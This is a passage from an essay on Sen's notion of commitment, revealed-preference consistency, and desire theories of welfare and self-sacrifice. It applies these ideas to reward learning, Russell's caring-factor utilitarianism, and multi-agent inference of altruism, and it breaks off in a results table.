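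Pettit accepts that people modify their goals, but he objects that goal-displacing commitment makes no sense, because doing something intentionally means doing it for the sake of some goal. If the passenger lowered the shade on purpose, he must have had a goal, such as being courteous or letting his neighbour have his way. In Cudd's version of the objection, the commitment moves the passenger either from outside, in which case lowering the shade is not really his action, or from within, in which case it has become one of his own goals and has displaced nothing. Someone with no goal of her own in what she does would seem robotic or slavish. Pettit thinks that duty fits rational choice theory once we distinguish desires that people feel, such as hunger, from desires that they need not feel, such as the passenger's desire to lower the shade.

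Hans Bernhard Schmid defends Sen by appealing to shared goals. If four friends carry a piano upstairs, the goal of getting it there belongs to them together, and each can act on it without also having it as a private goal. Sen himself had written that "'We' may be the natural unit of first-person decision." Schmid's account explains how people can act on a goal that is not simply their own. But a goal people share is also partly each person's own, so Pettit could accept most of this account. The passenger and his neighbour also don't seem to belong to any team.

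Sen's main example was the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players each get \$3 if both cooperate and \$2 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets \$4 and leaves the other with \$1. Each player earns a dollar more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who care only about their own money both defect and get \$2. Now suppose that each acts as if she ranked joint cooperation above cheating a partner who cooperates, and trusts the other to do the same. They both cooperate and get \$3, which is better for each by her real ranking. Cudd takes this to show why it can be rational to act on a ranking that is not one's own. But it shows most clearly that the pair does better. Each player gains from the other's willingness to cooperate, and would still make another dollar by defecting. According to Sen, people cooperate anyway because thinking in this way is part of living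 in a community.

Cudd's own reply is to widen the idea of agency. In her view, people act as agents when they respond to norms, including norms they have absorbed and no longer notice, which she calls tacit commitments. Her example is Anil, who picks out a mango. He may want to impress his girlfriend with his authentic Indian cooking, which is a goal of his own. Or he may cook the food of his homeland out of habit, in which case he need not have had any goal in mind. This account fits the many non-optimised choices that people make from habit or custom, but it fits the passenger on the plane less well, because he knows exactly what he is doing and would rather not do it.

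The passenger's case depends largely on what counts as a goal. If a goal is whatever guides a deliberate action, then Pettit is right, and nothing the passenger could do would prove otherwise. But if a goal is a result that someone would welcome even if no rule or request called for it, the passenger has none, since he would have been just as happy if his neighbour had fallen asleep.

### One ranking or several

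Sen's remedy was to give people more than one ranking. Someone can rank actions by her own welfare, by the welfare of everyone involved, or by some moral principle. She can then rank these rankings by which she thinks it best to have or to act on. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) gives the example of wishing that one liked vegetarian food more. A person might like lamb more than lentils, think it would be better to prefer lentils, and order the lentils. Sen described this as a structure and not yet a theory, since it does not specify which ranking will determine her choice.

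Sen was also unsure how much committed action a maximising theory could explain. Elizabeth Anderson objected that he had given no account of rationality that makes sense of such action, and he replied that she had underestimated how far the maximising framework could be stretched. Yet in 1986 he had proposed that a choice is rational if the person choosing would not reject it on reflection, and had added that this person might not be maximising anything. Cudd concludes from this that Sen did not think goal-displacing commitment fits a maximising theory.

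Hausman (2005), in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, agrees with Sen that choices do not define preferences and that many considerations affect them. Unlike Sen, he argues that economists should keep a single notion of preference and study the many things that determine it. *Preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations*, Lehtinen's (2013) review of Hausman's later book, explains that for Hausman a preference is a person's ranking of her options once she has taken account of everything that matters to her. Her choices depend only on this ranking, her beliefs and what she is able to do. The ranking must therefore already reflect her duties. Since the passenger accepts the rules of courtesy, he prefers, all things considered, to lower the shade, and nobody can deliberately choose against a preference of this kind.

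Hausman argues that economists already use the word this way, and that everyone else roughly does too. This usage also separates what a preference is from what it depends on. His main argument is that if the numbers in a game leave out the players' sense of duty, no one can use them to predict what the players will do. "If preference and belief do not determine choice, what will?" he asks. On this view, two people who cooperate in the game above, where the payoffs are in dollars, are either irrational or care about something besides dollars, and if they care about something else, they were never in a prisoner's dilemma.

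Lehtinen replies that in game theory, preferences and beliefs don't determine choices by themselves. The theorist also needs a solution concept, which is a rule for getting from what the players want and believe to what they will do. Commitment might be part of that rule, though he admits that nobody knows quite how to write such a rule down. He also finds it implausible that the passenger preferred to lower the shade, because the passenger knew his options and, by his own account, chose the one he liked less.

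Hausman's single ranking does not treat every choice as good for the chooser, because it makes no claim about welfare. It also lets economists go on using utility functions for people with a strong sense of duty. But it leaves out conflict within a person. If Ana resolves to keep the money for the rent and then gives it away in a weak moment, her all-things-considered ranking must have put giving first at that moment. Hausman acknowledges that the notion is no use for discussing weakness of will or self-control, and thinks economists can usually do without these concepts, but someone who wants to help Ana may need them.

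### The last apple

Sen's examples about manners make this dispute testable. In one that Cudd describes, people take turns picking from a basket of apples and mangoes. Someone who would take a mango if two were left takes an apple when there is only one mango, to avoid looking greedy or depriving the next person. In a simpler version, a guest takes an apple from a fruit bowl when there are two but takes nothing when there is only one.

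Write $n$ for taking nothing, $a$ and $b$ for taking one or the other of two equally good apples, and $C(S)$ for the options that she is willing to choose from a menu $S$. Then

$$C(\{n, a\}) = \{n\}, \qquad C(\{n, a, b\}) = \{a, b\}.$$

These choices violate a condition that Sen called property $\alpha$. If an option is among the best on a long menu, it must also be among the best on any shorter menu that includes it:

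$$x \in C(T) \ \text{ and } \ x \in S \subseteq T \;\Rightarrow\; x \in C(S).$$

Apple $a$ is among her choices from the long menu but not from the short one, although both menus include it. No utility function over $n$, $a$ and $b$ can describe her, because her choices from the long menu require $U(a) \ge U(n)$ and her choice from the short one requires $U(n) > U(a)$. Although she isn't confused, her choices contradict each other in the way that GARP forbids for choices from budgets.

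The obvious repair is to describe her options more fully. Taking the last apple is a different act from taking an apple and leaving one for somebody else. If we write $\ell$ for taking the last apple, her menus are $\{n, \ell\}$ and $\{n, a, b\}$. If $U(a) = U(b) = 2$, $U(n) = 1$ and $U(\ell) = 0$, she maximises utility both times. Her choices no longer violate property $\alpha$, because neither menu contains the other. The new description is also closer to how she sees the matter, since she objects to taking the last apple.

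Sen preferred to treat such manners as constraints that people impose on themselves. On this account the guest likes apples better than nothing whichever menu she faces, but she rules out the last one and then takes the best of what remains. Hausman objects that a constraint is a fact about what someone can choose, and she could take the last apple. The two accounts fit her behaviour equally well. But if the host picks up the last apple and insists that she take it, she will probably accept with pleasure, provided she likes apples and only her manners held her back. A theorist who redescribes the options has to add another for this case, the last apple when the host insists, with its own utility.

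There is no natural end to this. Take any pattern of choices at all, and describe each option as a pair $(x, S)$, meaning "choosing $x$ from the menu $S$". Then let

$$U(x, S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \in C(S) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This function fits every choice. It fits the polite guest, but also a guest who, for no reason, takes an apple from a bowl of two, refuses one from a bowl of three and takes one again from a bowl of four. Because no option appears on two menus, no two choices can conflict. The function also doesn't predict what either guest would do with a bowl of five. Self-imposed constraints have the same weakness. If a theorist may assume any constraint, he can assume that people rule out everything they do not choose.

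This would remove the only claim that observation could refute. Sen had already complained that economists explain behaviour by preferences and then define preferences by behaviour, which results in "a remarkably mute theory". He agreed with Paul Samuelson that the theory is not meaningless, because it requires people's choices to be consistent and they might not be. But he thought consistency was hard to check in ordinary life. If the guest takes an apple today and a pear tomorrow, she may just like variety, and if months have passed, her tastes may have changed. Sen guessed that, if polled, some economists would call the theory impossible to refute, some would call it refutable but so far unrefuted, and some would call it plainly false.

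### Limits on redescription

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome proposed that we may treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But when the choice is between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering, because it would be cowardly to stay. His choices are circular unless staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home when he could have visited Rome. Broome's rule lets Maurice make that distinction if it is rational to care about cowardice. The guest can likewise distinguish the last apple from other apples, but not apples on Tuesdays from apples on Wednesdays. Before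 testing whether anyone is consistent, an observer who uses this rule has to decide what it is rational to care about, which she can't learn from a record of choices.

Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura suggested writing down the norm separately. For each menu, the theorist lists the options that the norm forbids and tests whether the person's choices among the permitted options are consistent. A guest who never takes the last piece of fruit can still fail this test, for example by wavering between apples and pears when there are plenty of both. The list of forbidden options has to be based on something other than her choices, such as local customs or what she says about them, because otherwise the theorist could again explain any choice.

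Franz Dietrich and the philosopher Christian List describe options by their properties, which may include how an option relates to the rest of the menu. Being an apple and being the last of its kind are both properties, and the theorist supposes that a person ranks combinations of them. The same properties appear on other menus, so the explanation can be tested there. If the guest turned down the apple because it was the last of its kind, she should also leave the last mango, and she should take an apple when there are three. If she takes the last mango, the theorist must look for another property, such as her being the only person at the table who likes mangoes, and test that too. This seems the most useful of the three limits for predicting what people will do, because it allows any property to matter to a person but requires it to matter on more than one menu.

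### What a reward function could hold

The same problem appears in machine learning when the fruit is described too simply. Suppose the guest takes a lone apple one time in ten, but takes an apple nine times in ten when there are two. If a Boltzmann model scores only "apple" and "nothing", her behaviour with one apple implies odds of 1 to 9 of taking it. Adding an equally good apple doubles those odds to 2 to 9, so the model predicts that she will take an apple from a bowl of two about 18 percent of the time, a fifth of her actual rate.

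A reward function that scores actions in states can do better, because the state can include how many apples are in the bowl. Taking an apple might score 1 when there are two and −1 when there is one, with 0 for taking nothing. But a function with a separate score for every action in every state could fit any behaviour, just like the utility function over pairs $(x, S)$. To predict choices about mangoes from choices about apples, the system needs a feature such as "takes the last one", which someone has to supply or the system has to discover.

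Reward models for language models usually score each response to a prompt without regard to the response it is being compared with. A rater might prefer a blunt answer to a vague one, a vague answer to a joke, and a joke to the blunt answer, because each alternative changes what it would mean to choose the other. A single score for each response cannot represent these circular preferences, just as a single number for each holiday cannot represent Maurice's.

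Many commitments can be described as preferences. Cudd counts three kinds of explanation that a maximising theory can accommodate. Someone may keep her word to build a reputation, or throw away a full pack of cigarettes to restrain herself. She may adopt a principle after thinking about it, or embrace a moral demand as one of her own goals. A learned reward function could represent all of these if its inputs included the facts she responds to. For a promise, the inputs would have to include the past, because two people with the same money and friends may differ only in that one promised to repay a loan.

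Goal-displacing commitments are harder to describe as preferences. A function can copy the behaviour, but it then attributes the goal to the person who acted on it. A system that watched the passenger on the plane might infer that he likes dark cabins or likes his neighbours to play computer games. A function that took the neighbour's wishes as an input and gave a high score to granting reasonable requests would come closer, but it would still leave out that the passenger would rather nobody had asked.

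Whose goal a person is pursuing matters most when the commitment harms them. Cudd notes that some people defer to others because they have come to believe they deserve second-class treatment. If a woman has learned to put her brothers' wishes before her own, a reward function fitted to her choices would give their wishes a high weight, and a machine that maximised it on her behalf would be serving her brothers.

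A single ranking of dishes also cannot represent a person's wish to like lentils more than lamb. If she usually gives in and orders the lamb, a function fitted to her choices will rank lamb first. Designers could add a second function for the kind of person she wants to be, but they would then need to know which of the two should guide the machine, and they can't learn that from what she orders.

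Sen concluded that evidence for commitment must come from introspection and discussion as well as from observed choices. The guest could explain in a sentence that she did not want to take the last apple. An observer with only a record of the fruit she took would have to guess this from her choices across many bowls.

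## If someone wants to make a sacrifice, does helping them do it benefit them?

The technical meaning of "utility" doesn't imply that people are better off when they get what they prefer, but some philosophers believe this as a claim about what welfare is. According to the desire theory of welfare, getting what she wants is good in itself for a person, and failing to get it is bad for her. Chris Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, counts this among the leading theories of welfare. It appeals partly because it is hard to believe we can benefit people by giving them things they will never take any interest in. Under Harsanyi's similar principle of preference autonomy, the final test of what is good for someone can only be her own wants.

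If the theory is right, a machine benefits people by satisfying their preferences. A problem arises when someone wants to give something up.

### Overvold's argument

Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, argued that a common form of the desire theory makes self-sacrifice impossible. The argument runs as follows:

1. The option that is best for a person is the one she most wants, all things considered, when she is fully informed.
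2. When a person acts voluntarily, she does what she most wants to do.
3. So when she acts voluntarily and is fully informed, she does what is best for her.
4. A self-sacrifice is a voluntary and informed act that leaves her worse off than an available alternative would have.
5. So nobody can ever make a self-sacrifice.

His example is a father who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college. The father is not rich, but he has a large life insurance policy, so after careful thought he kills himself and makes it look like an accident. The sons get their education and lead happy lives. *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* (Heathwood, 2011) adds that if the father had lived, he would have felt guilty from time to time, got over it, and had a long and satisfying life. He plainly gave up a great deal. Yet he knew all this and still preferred to die, so the first two steps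 imply that dying was the best thing for him.

Sen's complaint about definitional egoism does not refute this argument, because Sen showed that economists were switching between two senses of a word, whereas desire theorists explicitly claim that preference and welfare are linked. Overvold criticised Richard Brandt's version of the theory, and Brandt accepted the criticism in 1982.

The second step relies on a broad sense of "want". Overvold let the word cover any motive, so that someone who acts from duty wants to do her duty. One could object that a moral belief can move a person who has no desire to act on it, in which case Ana's dutiful gift satisfies no desire of hers and does her no good. But Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, points out that desire also moves people to make sacrifices. The objection doesn't cover someone who gives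 up her life for a person she loves while believing that she ought not to.

### Counting only some desires

Overvold's own remedy was to count a desire towards a person's welfare only if it is for something that could not happen at a given time unless she existed then. The sons can go to college whether or not their father is alive, so his desire that they go does not count. His remaining desires, such as the desire to go on living, favoured the other option.

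The rule also gives a sensible answer in a case from Derek Parfit. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who is thought to be dying, wanting him to recover, and never hearing of him again. If the stranger recovers, it seems odd to say that the recovery made Parfit's own life better.

But the rule excludes too much. Some people want their team to win as much as they want anything, and Heathwood finds it implausible that a win doesn't benefit them just because the team could have won without them. The same goes for parents whose children do well.

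Overvold's rule also counts too much as a benefit. Ana cannot do her duty unless she exists, so if she most wants to do her duty, the rule counts the satisfaction of that desire as a gain for her. Barrett (2025) makes this objection in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* and credits it to David Velleman. The objection is serious because the rule then counts the father's act, which he did from love, as a sacrifice, but excludes the sacrifices that people make from duty.

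Brandt (1991), in *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice*, also finds the restriction counterintuitive. He rejects the whole desire theory, partly because we don't think an event is worthwhile for someone who doesn't like it when it happens. His other reason is that desires change. Suppose a man wants for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday but dreads it when the day arrives. A desire theorist has to say whether the old desires still count, and Brandt thought there was no sensible answer.

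Barrett instead holds that a person benefits only from getting what she wants for her own sake, and that the more she wants it, the more she benefits. A father may want his daughter to win a prize for her sake or for his own. Who has the desire, what it is for and how strong it is could be the same in both cases, so Barrett distinguishes them by a fourth feature, the person for whose sake one wants the thing. On this view, doing her duty does not make Ana better off if she wants to do it for the stranger's sake or for nobody's in particular, but it does if being an upright person is a project she has for her own sake.

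Barrett argues that his proposal is not circular, because someone can want a thing for another person's own sake without thinking it is good for her. A parent can want a grown-up child to become a better person, for the child's sake, while believing that virtue will make the child worse off. That seems right, and his proposal sorts the cases better than Overvold's does. But it rests on a fact about desire that he thinks we cannot explain in other terms, and that may make no difference to behaviour. Two fathers could push equally hard for the prize for different people's sakes. A utility function can represent what each father wants and how much he wants it, but not for whose sake.

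### Adding up a whole life

Heathwood's 2011 paper keeps every desire and changes how the theory adds them up. The first step of Overvold's argument ranks possible lives by which one the person now prefers. Heathwood calls this Life Preferentism and thinks it is the wrong form of the theory. One should instead go through each life and note every occasion on which the person gets what she wants at the time, and every occasion on which she does not. If $s_i$ is the strength of a desire, the value of a life $L$ for the person who leads it is

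$$W(L) = \sum_{\text{satisfied in } L} s_i \;-\; \sum_{\text{frustrated in } L} s_i .$$

The father's short life satisfies one very strong desire, while his long life would frustrate that desire but satisfy decades of others. The long life can easily have the higher total of desire satisfaction even though he prefers the short one. So he made a sacrifice, and the theory can count it as one without excluding his love for his sons.

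A critic might answer that nobody who vividly understood these totals would choose the lower one. Heathwood gives a counterexample in which an evil genius offers a good Samaritan two lives. In one, she lives in luxury, as she wants to, while everyone else is miserable. In the other, she toils and hates it, while everyone else flourishes. She chooses the second life, knowing that the first would satisfy far more of her desires.

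Sacrifices that last only an evening are harder for Heathwood to explain. A woman badly wants to go to a disco with her friends but spends Friday night helping at a soup kitchen because she thinks it right. She could leave at any time but stays, so it seems that throughout the evening she most wants to be there, and is therefore having the better night. Heathwood replies that how good the disco would have been for her depends on the desires she would have had there, such as to hear the next song or keep dancing with her partner, and these might well have been stronger than her desire to stay at the soup kitchen. If she would instead have spent the night at the disco wishing she were at the soup kitchen, he doubts that she sacrificed anything, though she still deserves praise.

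This test would be hard to run on real people because it depends on what someone would have wanted during an evening that never happened.

### Desires that fail to move us

Mariqueo-Russell accepts Heathwood's way of adding up but thinks it misdescribes some sacrifices. His example is a volunteer who spends a sunny day handing out dull but important leaflets about air pollution when she could be lying in the park. She feels as if she is acting against her stronger desire right now, and her loss does not seem to lie in the future or in desires she would have had elsewhere.

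He therefore denies that desires always move us in proportion to their strength. Suppose her desire to be in the park has a strength of 8 and her desire to help the campaign has a strength of 5, but the weaker desire has more influence on what she does. She hands out leaflets, which satisfies the weaker desire and frustrates the stronger one, for a net score of −3, whereas going to the park would have given her +3.

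Mariqueo-Russell uses severe depression as independent evidence that the strength of a desire can differ from how much it motivates someone to act. One man wanted so much to be at his son's wedding that he prepared for it by undergoing electroshock therapy, though he had always hated the idea. On the day, he could not get out of bed, and he said that it broke his heart. It would be perverse to conclude that he did not really want to go.

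If this is right, choices measure how strongly desires move people, which may differ from how strongly people hold them. A Boltzmann model fitted to the volunteer's weekends would give leafleting the higher utility, even though she desires the alternative more strongly. The drawback of this view is that the strength of a desire has to show up in something other than action, such as what she feels or says.

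### What the system would record

All these replies to Overvold give up the idea that a free and informed choice shows what is best for the person who makes it. Anyone who builds a system to satisfy preferences has to give it up too, or the system will help someone make a sacrifice and record it as a benefit to them.

Suppose an assistant has learned that Ana's utility is her own dollars plus half of the stranger's. Keeping the money scores 10. Giving leaves her with six dollars and the stranger with twelve, which scores $6 + 0.5 \times 12 = 12$. The assistant makes the gift for her and records a gain of 2. If only her own money affects her welfare here, she is four dollars worse off.

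Whether helping someone make a sacrifice benefits her depends on what she would have done without the help. If she would have given the money anyway, an assistant that saves her a trip to the bank leaves her slightly better off. If she could not have given it without help, the assistant makes her loss possible. She may still have excellent reasons to want that help, and whether the assistant should provide it is a separate question. But a record that counts the gift as a gain for her would mislead anyone who used it to decide who is doing well and who is owed something.

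### Counting Bob twice

The mistake has larger effects when a system serves several people and adds up their utilities. Stuart Russell, who helped to formulate inverse reinforcement learning, proposes machines whose only objective is to realise human preferences. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, suggests dividing a person's preferences into those for her own intrinsic well-being and those for the well-being of others. For two people, Alice and Bob, he writes

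$$U_A = w_A + C_{AB}\, w_B, \qquad U_B = w_B + C_{BA}\, w_A,$$

where $w$ is a person's own well-being and the "caring factor" $C_{AB}$ is how much Alice cares about Bob's. A machine that serves them both maximises the sum,

$$U_A + U_B = (1 + C_{BA})\, w_A + (1 + C_{AB})\, w_B .$$

Suppose Alice cares half as much about Bob as about herself, and Bob cares only about himself. Then the sum is $w_A + 1.5\, w_B$. Alice's welfare counts once, because only she cares about it, while Bob's counts once because he cares about it and another half because Alice does.

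Now let the machine divide 100 units of some resource, and let each person's welfare be the square root of what they get, so that every extra unit adds a little less. The sum is highest when Bob gets $1.5^2 = 2.25$ times as much as Alice, which gives her about 31 units and him about 69. The result for other caring factors, with Bob still selfish, is as follows:

| How much Alice cares about Bob | Split Alice would choose (Alice–Bob) | Split that maximises the summed utilities |
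|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (she wants him to do badly) | 100–0 | 80–20 |
| 0 | 100–0 | 50–50 |
| 0.5 | 80–20 | 31–69 |
| 1 (as much as about herself) | 50–50 | 20–80 |

The kinder Alice is, the less she gets. The machine also takes far more from her than she would choose to give. If she cares about Bob exactly as much as about herself, she would split the resource equally, but the machine leaves her with a fifth of it.

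Russell notes that the nicer person (Bob, in his telling) will typically end up with less well-being. He replies that this person may still be happier overall, because he cares how the other is doing, and that he would be at peace with the outcome and even resist a transfer back to himself. The claim about resisting is false in the example above, where Alice is the nicer one. At 31–69, moving one more unit to Alice adds 1.5 times as much to her welfare as it takes from Bob's, and she would welcome the transfer at any ratio above 0.5. If Bob is selfish, she would welcome a transfer however much she cares about him, because the machine stops when her marginal welfare is $1 + C_{AB}$ times his, and she would prefer it to stop at $C_{AB}$ times. She would resist a transfer only if both of them cared so much that their caring factors multiplied to more than 1.

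Russell's comparison with a father and his newborn daughter seems convincing because a very large caring factor makes the gap between the father's weighting and the machine's small. A father who weighs his daughter's welfare at ten times his own would hardly notice the difference if a machine weighed it at eleven times.

Whether Alice has been wronged depends partly on why she cares about Bob, and the same utility function describes her whether she acts from what Sen called sympathy or from commitment. If she acts from sympathy, half of Bob's welfare reaches her as gladness. Her total welfare at 31–69 is then about 9.7 and Bob's is 8.3, so she is the better off of the two and the machine has counted a real benefit. If she acts from commitment, Bob's welfare adds nothing to hers. Her welfare is then only 5.5, and the two of them together have less than an equal split would have given them.

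### Which wishes about other people should count?

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about the goods and opportunities people want for themselves, from external preferences, about what other people should have. He argued that counting external preferences undermines the promise to treat everyone as an equal, even when the preferences are kind. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim favour the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their preference, each swimmer benefits from other people's preferences in addition to his own.

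This also works against people without friends. Suppose a machine divides 100 units between two patients, and only one has friends, two people who each care half as much about him as about themselves. His welfare gets a weight of 2 and the other patient's gets a weight of 1, so under the square-root rule he receives 80 units and the other patient receives 20.

The case against counting malicious wishes is easier to make. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, uses Sen's example of two societies. In one, the government taxes a rich person to help a poor one. In the other, it lets the poor person torture the rich one for pleasure. If each person's utility is the same in both societies, anyone who judges by utilities alone must call them equally good. The philosopher R. M. Hare defended utilitarianism by saying that in real life a sadist's pleasure hardly ever outweighs the victim's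 suffering. Chang answers that one can always add persecutors until their combined pleasure does.

Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, first published in 1986, calls such preferences a continual embarrassment to moralities based on what people want. His remedy is to launder preferences, or clean them up, before adding them together. He also observes that information about why people want something is still information about their utilities, so a utilitarian who considers motives has not abandoned utility.

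Harsanyi held that a person's own preferences determine what is good for him, but he wanted to ignore preferences that spring from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another. He later excluded kind preferences about others too, so that people with many well-wishers would not count for more.

Russell follows Harsanyi's earlier view: he would count kindness but put "a (cautious) thumb on the scales of justice" against malice. In the table, a spiteful Alice then drops from 80 units to 50, the same as an indifferent Alice, while a kind Alice stays at 31.

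The main reason to count kind preferences is respect for what people care about. A mother may care more about her son's operation than about anything that happens to her, and a machine that ignored this would ignore most of what matters to her. Russell adds that some people mind inequality itself, and that counting such preferences gives weight to people's own moral views without making designers choose among them. One can also argue that nothing is counted twice, since everyone has one vote and Alice may give a third of hers to Bob. But Bob's welfare then has twice the weight of hers, which reduces her share further, to 20 units.

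One objection is that the rule leaves people worse off for being kind, even by their own standards. With a caring factor of 0.5, Alice's utility is about 9.7 at the 31–69 split the rule gives her, and 10.6 at the 50–50 split she would get if the machine treated her as indifferent to Bob. If the machine also counted malice, she could get the 80–20 split she likes best by pretending to be spiteful. A machine that learns from behaviour would therefore give her a reason to act as if she cared less about Bob than she does.

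When dividing things between people, it seems better to count each person's welfare once, including any gladness they get from others, and leave them free to give away what they receive. If Alice cares twice as much about Bob as about herself, she would get 50 units and choose to give him 30. This rule does not help with wishes that no gift can fulfil, such as the wish for a war to end. For those wishes, ignoring what people want for others would mean ignoring their convictions, but one can consult their convictions without counting the result as a benefit to them.

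Any rule that treats kindness, malice and self-interest differently needs separate figures for each. In a 2019 talk, Russell (2019), in *Provably Beneficial AI*, put the policy on malice in two words, "zero out", and applied it to sadism, pride and envy alike. His book is more hesitant about pride and envy, which may be essential to self-esteem and are hard to separate from caring. If $E$ is how much Alice envies Bob and $P$ is how much pride she takes in being ahead of him, his formula becomes

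$$U_A = (1 + E + P)\, w_A + (C_{AB} - E - P)\, w_B .$$

Suppose one Alice has a caring factor of 0.6, an envy of 0.2 and no pride, so her utility is $1.2\, w_A + 0.4\, w_B$. A second Alice has a caring factor of one third and no envy. Both weigh their own welfare three times as heavily as Bob's, so they make the same choices. If the machine could detect the envy and removed it, the first Alice would get 28 units and the second 36.

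## Can a machine that watches people separate concern for others from self-interest?

Separate figures for kindness and self-interest are easiest to get when everybody wants money and the machine knows it. Suppose Ana's utility is her own dollars plus the stranger's dollars times a weight $\lambda$. Keeping the ten dollars is worth 10 and giving is worth $6 + 12\lambda$, so giving is better by $12\lambda - 4$. In a Boltzmann model, beta times this difference equals the natural logarithm of the odds that she gives. Ana gives nine times in ten, so the odds are 9 to 1. The logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, which means that

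$$\beta\,(12\lambda - 4) = 2.2 .$$

One equation cannot settle two unknowns. Every row of this table fits Ana's record equally well:

| $\beta$ | $\lambda$ | How often she would give if the stranger got only \$4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.16 | 61 percent |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 35 percent |
| 1 | 0.52 | 13 percent |
| 5 | 0.37 | almost never |

She might care about the stranger twice as much as about herself but choose carelessly, or care about the stranger a third as much as about herself and rarely make a mistake.

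The last column suggests a way to find out, which is to offer Ana a second choice where she gives up four dollars and the stranger gets four. Write $L_{12}$ and $L_4$ for the logarithm of the odds that she gives at each price. Then $L_{12} = \beta(12\lambda - 4)$ and $L_4 = \beta(4\lambda - 4)$, and solving the pair gives

$$\beta = \frac{L_{12} - 3L_4}{8}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{L_{12} - L_4}{L_{12} - 3L_4} .$$

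If she gives 35 percent of the time at the new price, beta is about 0.5 and $\lambda$ about 0.70. The estimate is rough if she makes the new choice only ten times, because three gifts would put $\lambda$ at 0.64 and four at 0.76, even if the 90 percent were exact. A third price can test the whole model, which predicts that she will give 69 percent of the time if the stranger gets eight dollars.

Ana's lapses help the observer narrow down $\lambda$. If she always gave when the stranger would get twelve dollars and never when he would get four, her choices would show only that $\lambda$ lies between a third and one.

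### When people want different things

The calculation works because dollars provide a common scale and the observer already knows that both people want them. Two colleagues may want quite different things, and then an observer has to infer what each of them wants as well as how much they care about each other. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, study this problem for groups of agents who act in a shared environment. Agent $i$ in a group $g$ maximises

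$$R_i = r_i + \lambda_i\, \bar{r}_{-i} .$$

The intrinsic reward $r_i$ is what the agent wants for itself, and it depends only on the state of the environment and the agent's own action. The agent puts weight $\lambda_i$ on $\bar{r}_{-i}$, the average intrinsic reward of the other members of the group. For two agents, this is Russell's formula with $\lambda$ as the caring factor. An agent is selfish if $\lambda$ is zero, and if $\lambda$ is −1, it wants to harm others as much as it wants to benefit itself.

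Villin and Dimitrakakis first assume that the agents are in a quantal response equilibrium, where each makes a Boltzmann response to what the others do. An observer cannot recover the rewards by watching one group in equilibrium, even if it already knows every $\lambda$. Suppose one chef is rewarded only when soup is delivered, while another gets part of that reward when the soup is cooked and has the same amount, plus interest, deducted on delivery. Their total rewards are the same, so they behave in the same way, and the observer cannot tell whether a chef likes cooking or delivering. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, likewise point out that one equilibrium can fit many sets of rewards, some of which change what kind of game the agents are playing.

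The observer can fix this by watching the chef with a different partner. The size of the advance needed depends on what her partner tends to do next, so an advance that cancels out with one partner usually will not with another. The observer can then reject the false explanation because it fits the chef's behaviour with only one of the two partners.

Villin and Dimitrakakis turn this into a theorem. If an observer sees each agent in two groups whose members behave differently enough, the record determines every $\lambda$ exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant. To say what "differently enough" means, let $T_a^{g}$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the agent takes action $a$ and the rest of group $g$ act as they usually do. Let $\gamma$ be the rate at which agents discount the future, $|S|$ the number of states and $m$ the number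 of actions. The condition is

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma T_{a_1}^{g} & I - \gamma T_{a_1}^{g'} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma T_{a_m}^{g} & I - \gamma T_{a_m}^{g'} \end{pmatrix} = 2|S| - 1 .$$

The matrix has $2|S|$ columns and its rank is one short of the maximum, so the only change to the agent's expected future rewards that would be undetectable in both groups is a constant shift. One extra agent is enough to form the groups. For example, three chefs who work in pairs make three pairs, and each chef appears in two of them.

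The proof asks how an observer could have the wrong $\lambda$ for one agent and still fit the record. She would have to compensate elsewhere:

- She could change the future rewards the agent expects. But these can shift only by a constant, while a mistake about $\lambda$ matters more in some states than in others.
- She could change the agent's own intrinsic rewards. But a change that hides the mistake in one group will not hide it in another, where the partners behave differently.
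- She could change the partners' intrinsic rewards. But then she would no longer fit the partners' own behaviour.

The proof rules out each of these changes individually but does not cover combinations of them. It also assumes that the partners' rewards vary from state to state. If a chef's partners did not care what happened, nothing she did could show how much she cared about them.

### Recovering altruism in random games

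The theorem assumes perfect knowledge of everyone's behaviour and of beta. Real records are finite, so Villin and Dimitrakakis developed two Bayesian methods that, like Jeon and colleagues' scheme, update probabilities over candidate rewards.

The direct method takes a candidate set of rewards and altruism weights, computes the equilibrium it implies, and calculates how likely that equilibrium was to produce the record. This is slow because each candidate needs a new equilibrium. The policy-oriented method first estimates from the record alone how each agent behaves in each group. It then favours candidates under which that behaviour is nearly stable, scoring them by $e^{-c\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ measures instability and $c$ sets how strictly to penalise it. $\Delta$ can be either the imitation gap, which is how much some agent could gain by changing its behaviour, or the stability gap,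 which is how far some agent's behaviour lies from a Boltzmann response to the others. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) report average running times in the appendices to the preprint of about six minutes for the policy-oriented method with the stability gap and an hour and three quarters for the direct method.

They tested both methods on randomly generated three-player games with 512 states. Four simulated agents, with altruism weights anywhere from −5 to 5, played in all four possible groups of three. Two existing methods, multi-agent marginal Q-learning (MAMQL) and multi-agent adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (MAAIRL), served as rivals. Each method got 200 recorded games, either all from one group or divided among the four. In this table of errors in the inferred altruism weights, 1 is the error expected from random guessing:

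| Method | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-oriented, stability gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
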